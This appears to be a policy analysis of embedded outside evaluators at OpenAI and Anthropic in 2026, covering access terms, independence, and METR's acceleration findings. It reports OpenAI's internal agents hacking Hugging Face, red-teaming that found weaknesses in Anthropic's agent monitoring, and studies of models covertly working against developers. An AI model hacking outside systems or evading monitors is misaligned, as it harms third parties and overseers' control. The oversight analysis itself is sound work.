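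A second check works best when it can repeat a definite measurement. For example, an AI company could ask another evaluator to repeat a test of whether a model helps with hacking. If it asked another ethicist whether a product should exist, Elliott's objection would still apply, because a different answer would not show that either ethicist had been captured.

Support for rotating reviewers comes mostly from custom, since nobody in these cases tested rotation on its own. Gujarat's old system already barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and false reports were still common. Each new auditor had the same reason to please the owner. Rotation might work better where the main problem is familiarity, as it may be among bank examiners.

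Limits on later employment have the weakest evidence of the four. A year's wait makes it harder for a bank to reward a lenient examiner with a job, but Agarwal and colleagues found no evidence that hopes of a job in banking explained the state examiners' leniency. Differences in resources and in concern for the local economy seemed to matter more. Charnock and colleagues suggest cooling-off periods for AI evaluators mainly to protect companies' secrets, and such a rule could help with that even if it did nothing to prevent capture.

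## Outside evaluators working inside OpenAI and Anthropic

Until 2026, outside testers mostly examined AI models before release by sending them questions over the internet. That year, OpenAI and Anthropic began letting evaluators work on their premises and examine things customers never see, such as the software that monitors the companies' own AI agents. Like the examiners whom regulators station in large banks, these evaluators have a separate employer but depend on the host for information. Unlike banks, which cannot lawfully turn examiners away, OpenAI and Anthropic invited their evaluators and negotiated the terms.

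### From one visitor to a pilot programme

In March 2026 the first of these evaluators, an employee of METR, spent three weeks testing some of the systems that monitor and secure Anthropic's internal agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. According to *Red teaming Anthropic's internal agent monitoring systems*, a summary of the exercise, Anthropic received the full 26-page report, while some METR staff received only a redacted version.

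METR had more distant access in its other work that spring. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies let METR test their most capable internal models, read the models' raw reasoning and see private information about how staff used and monitored AI. The companies then approved what private information METR could disclose.

The second visit followed the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI in July and August, investigating the agents' behavior. Charnock and colleagues write that the investigators could ask how OpenAI had put its datasets together, and that they requested a fuller set of transcripts when the first set had limitations. But they could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis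 to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The investigators could therefore describe what OpenAI's agents had done more confidently than they could explain why, because testing an explanation would have meant running the model again under different conditions.

The hack made outside scrutiny a public issue. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators on an ongoing basis. On 12 September, Sam Altman of OpenAI promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". The heads of xAI and Microsoft expressed general support.

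OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four organisations. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will review the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training.

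| Host and date | Evaluators | Size and length | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March | METR | One person for three weeks | Monitoring and security of internal agents |
| OpenAI, July and August | METR and Redwood | Six days | The Hugging Face hack |
| OpenAI, reported in October | METR and Redwood | Two people for three weeks | Monitoring of internal agents |
| Anthropic, August to October | METR | About 2.5 full-time staff for 11 weeks | How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research |
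| OpenAI, announced in November | Apollo | Six people for four months | Whether models subvert human control |
| OpenAI, from December | Transluce | A team for six weeks | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests |

The March exercise took three person-weeks. METR's later work at Anthropic took about 27, and Apollo's will take about 100 if all six people work full-time. That is a large increase in nine months, but the evaluators are still very few compared with the people building the models.

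Anthropic has put less in place than Amodei's pledge suggests. Its longest known visit from outside evaluators, METR's 11-week assessment, began a month before the pledge and ended on 29 October. As of 5 December, METR's website listed no newer embedded report. An ongoing arrangement would need an evaluator there between reports, and it is unclear whether any is working at Anthropic now.

### Seven design questions

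Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at GovAI, list seven design questions that the company and the evaluators need to answer before an embedded assessment begins.

| Question | Main options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What can evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents, restrictions on those agents, the models' alignment | All three at a minimum |
| How can they gather information? | Using systems, talking to staff, reading documents | All three, with the same access as employees who do similar work |
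| How long does the assessment last? | A fixed period, a flexible period, continuously | Continuously |
| When does it happen? | When the developer chooses, at intervals, after certain events, unannounced | Ongoing, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms govern it? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agree on all of them in advance |
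| What do evaluators publish? | Nothing, a statement that they visited, a summary, a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Where do unresolved concerns go? | Nowhere formal, a senior employee, an oversight body, a government body | A named senior employee, then the board or a similar body, and eventually the government |

Continuous assessment would let evaluators test whether a repair still works after engineers have changed the system around it. Evaluators who leave after three weeks have to rely on the company's account. But continuous presence also made bank examiners too friendly with banks, so the recommendation that would most improve evaluators' knowledge may also be the worst for their independence. Using several organisations could help, provided at least some of their staff work off site and review the evidence afresh.

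Companies have understandable reasons to hesitate. Evaluators on site may overhear secrets unrelated to their work or write down things that later hurt the company in court. Charnock and colleagues mention that a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. While assessments remain voluntary, a company can avoid this risk by refusing evaluators.

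Working on site can reduce some security risks because evaluators can use the company's devices instead of receiving sensitive access over the internet. METR reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and attackers later probed its publicly accessible infrastructure. METR believes nobody reached sensitive information, but a company could reasonably prefer not to send its best unreleased model to an outside network.

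### What OpenAI agreed to

Two months before the pilot, more than 100 researchers and organisation leaders signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Its five conditions are that evaluators should be independent, come from several organisations with different expertise, publish their methods and findings, have protection from retaliation, and get the same access as highly privileged employees. Transluce's chief executive and a member of METR's policy staff signed in a personal capacity.

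OpenAI's agreements do not meet several of these conditions. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out most of its terms in detail, and Apollo has published others.

| | What the Forum asks for | What OpenAI agreed to |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The same as senior employees who carry out comparable risk assessments | Transluce gets a handful of models, selected tests, many past transcripts and safety documents. It can ask for more, and OpenAI decides |
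| Contact with employees | Candid one-to-one conversations with relevant staff | Apollo can talk to pre-approved employees. If anyone else approaches, it must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation |
| Staff approval | Independent evaluators, with no specific rule about approving individuals | OpenAI approves each Transluce employee and can screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest |
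| Payment | No payment that depends on the findings, and no other significant business with the company | Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| Redaction | Only to protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security or public safety, and within a time limit | OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. It cannot ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable |
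| Internal-only models | Publication of findings, with no special exception for these models | Transluce can test at least one but cannot publish the results |
| Escalation | Prompt and unfiltered contact with the board | Transluce goes to its contact, then to executives and the board's Safety and Security Committee. It can approach the committee directly if that is not enough |

If OpenAI refuses to give Transluce the records of an alignment test, Transluce can take the disagreement to executives and then to the committee, but it cannot make OpenAI hand over the records. It can still report publicly what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how the refusal affected its conclusions. If the refused requests all concern one model, readers will at least know to be suspicious about that model.

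Apollo's rules for publishing what it learns in conversations are stricter. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system failed for two days, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, perhaps from logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule is sensible because employees can be mistaken and evaluators should not publish gossip, but it works badly for things that employees know and no record shows, such as whether a manager discouraged someone from reporting a failure.

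The restriction on internal-only models may be the most important. The models that hacked Hugging Face were internal to OpenAI. If Transluce found during the pilot that an unreleased model was deceiving its developers, it could tell the Safety and Security Committee, which will receive the complete findings, but it could not publish the result. The public might not learn about dangers in the models OpenAI is using privately, which are more capable than the ones people can already use.

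Even so, the terms improve on OpenAI's earlier practice. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from its contracts with outside testers. Testers needed written approval before publishing, and the contract terms were confidential. Transluce now has editorial control, subject to redactions, and has made the terms it signed public. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement.

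The Forum also wanted evaluators to have protection from retaliatory lawsuits and some assurance that they would not lose their funding over unflattering findings. Transluce's list of terms includes neither protection, and it includes no right to delay a training run or a release. The Forum did not ask for that right either, and its ideal evaluator can only investigate, escalate and publish.

### Whether the access is "employee-like"

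Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. It calls the pilot a first step and intends to follow it in early 2027 with a fuller assessment and broader access.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the evaluators had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She argued that these conversations help evaluators find their blind spots. None of the four could read OpenAI's internal Slack, the messaging system where staff discuss their work.

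Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, wrote on X that Altman's pledge was "just an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni had already urged the company to keep the pledge.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. A spokesperson said evaluators can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said it was giving evaluators deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

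OpenAI's point about standards is only partly right. The industry has not agreed on how much access an embedded evaluator should have, but the Forum had published its conditions two months earlier, and Transluce will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, an existing standard for outside evaluators. Altman had also promised a particular level of access, and the lack of an industry standard did not prevent OpenAI from providing it.

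Some of the restrictions also have precedents in nuclear inspections. Countries must approve each International Atomic Energy Agency inspector, and inspectors can visit only agreed points in declared facilities. OpenAI's right to approve evaluators is therefore less alarming than it sounds, provided OpenAI rejects people over security problems and not over inconvenient opinions.

The approved list of employees is harder to defend. Staff may tell on-site evaluators about concerns they have not raised with management. Charnock and colleagues list this as a risk to a company's secrets, but it also lets evaluators hear about problems that managers have missed. Employees may decide not to talk to an evaluator who must first inform OpenAI of the conversation, particularly after the company dismissed three people in a dispute over handling sensitive information. Limiting which secrets evaluators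 can take with them would protect OpenAI with less risk of silencing its staff.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the four organisations are good choices and welcomes the pilot because nobody forced OpenAI to do it. But he agrees that it does not meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI says the pilot fulfils its commitments under an accord with the White House, which Mowshowitz finds plausible. He considers Altman's pledge much stronger, and worries that OpenAI cited only the accord because it is backing away from the pledge. If he is right that the pledge is stronger, the accord does not require employee-like access, and OpenAI could comply with it fully while breaking the pledge.

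### Money, friends and the next invitation

Transluce refuses payment for the pilot, and METR took none for its assessment at Anthropic. METR did accept free tokens, the units companies use to measure and charge for use of their models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It used most of them to analyse data. METR had about $71 million in funding commitments from the six months to August 2026, so it could survive losing one company's goodwill better than a small organisation that depends on each new contract.

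Goodfire's position is more awkward because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models, although it also plans to publish. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal is a sign of independence, but a company that might still be for sale one day has a reason not to annoy a wealthy buyer. Goodfire could do useful safety work under these conditions, but it would be a mistake to count that work as an independent judgement of OpenAI.

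Careers create subtler ties. Mikita Balesni, another of the dismissed researchers, was a founding member of Apollo before he joined OpenAI, and Korbak once worked at Anthropic. Few people have the necessary skills, so evaluators will often know the people they are assessing and may hope to work with them. OpenAI's protocols for the pilot include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods. These rules can delay a move between employers but do little to limit the influence of friendships.

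All the evaluators also need OpenAI or Anthropic to invite them back. Transluce hopes for broader access in 2027, and METR has preliminarily agreed to test OpenAI's monitoring again. An evaluator could therefore soften a report to keep its access, even if it isn't paid. Transluce promises to name refused requests, which should make softening a report a little harder, because the public would see if a company ended the relationship after a critical report.

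### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most substantial public result so far concerns how much AI is speeding up the development of better AI, a question outsiders could hardly have answered alone. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined data on computing, staffing, AI use and the performance of released and unreleased models. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks.

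METR measured this mainly with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Since October 2025, the score had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the tests gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Overall, METR would not have been surprised by a true ratio as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

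The team then had to estimate how much of the speedup AI had caused, because Anthropic might have sped up for other reasons. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the team was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. The team tentatively guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the current acceleration. By that estimate, if the pace had doubled, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI. METR thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

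Readers cannot check most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR helpfully listed what it could and could not discuss, but acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. An evaluator's access therefore gives readers a reason to trust its judgement more, but it is not itself evidence for a conclusion, and readers still have to decide how far to trust that judgement.

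There is some reason to trust METR's finding that Anthropic's research was going unusually fast. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. However, Anthropic had little reason to resent the finding, which was alarming for the public but rather flattering for the company.

Inside access also changed the published estimate less than one might expect. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic had already estimated the acceleration at about 1.7 in one of its own documents. Adding newer internal models raised the estimate to 1.9. METR's independence probably mattered more than the new data, because an outsider had now examined Anthropic's private records and broadly agreed with the company.

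A companion report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), is a better test of whether METR will contradict its host. Anthropic's August risk report had discussed an early warning threshold for dramatic acceleration of AI research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not describing her own investigation, went further and thought the threshold now looked crossed. Anthropic had the right to redact the companion report too, but METR was still able to publish its disagreement.

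Most of the visible response came from outside Anthropic. NPR reports that the assessment worried people in the field about how soon AI might build more powerful AI by itself, and that some called for new regulation. The journalist Kelsey Piper suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz agreed, adding that lawmakers should want to see the unredacted report. No public evidence yet shows that Anthropic slowed its research or changed a release because of METR's findings.

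### Changes from evaluators and changes from the hack

Some repairs clearly began with an evaluator. Anthropic has patched some of the weaknesses METR found in March, and none of them severely undermined the company's main safety claims, according to the summary of the exercise. It is unclear whether Anthropic has fixed the rest. METR found the weaknesses four months before the Hugging Face hack, so the hack cannot have prompted the discovery. An Anthropic engineer might have found them eventually, but people who build a monitoring system tend to share the assumptions that make its faults hard to see.

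The effect of the later exercise at OpenAI is harder to separate from the effect of the hack. Evaluators found the faults, but OpenAI was under heavy pressure to improve its monitoring after the hack, so its own engineers were probably looking harder for faults by then. According to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026), OpenAI says it has patched all the vulnerabilities that affected the safeguards it actually uses, but METR has not evaluated that claim. The second test that METR and OpenAI have discussed could show whether the repairs work.

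The hack itself caused the most expensive change. OpenAI said it had "temporarily slowed model development" and suffered costly delays to its research. No evaluator ordered the slowdown, and the company would almost certainly have had to stop and repair its systems even if METR and Redwood had not come.

The hack also did more than the evaluators to bring about the September pledges. NPR reports that Altman made his promise after details of the attack had shaken the field and Anthropic had announced its own plans. The METR and Redwood investigation probably helped by making those details more credible. METR's March visit also made the promise easier to make, because it had shown that a company could let an outsider test sensitive systems without disaster. But without the hack, several chief executives probably would not have endorsed the idea within days of one another.

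Apollo Research argues, correctly, that tests of a finished model could not have caught the hack, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. But an embedded evaluator's access might not have been enough to prevent it. The two OpenAI employees who had warned executives about poor monitoring had more access than any evaluator in the pilot, and the executives did not take their advice. An evaluator who noticed the same problem would have needed more influence than those employees had, or the ability to take the matter to the board or the public before the hack happened.

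Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on development decisions. The OpenAI pilot has not yet tested how much influence they have. Transluce's six weeks were due to begin in early December, and Apollo's four months will run into 2027. Charnock and colleagues recommend that after an evaluation, a developer publish which of the evaluators' recommendations it will adopt, with a plan and regular progress reports. If OpenAI did this, outsiders could see what it had refused to do as well as what it had fixed, and could compare the refusals with any later problems.
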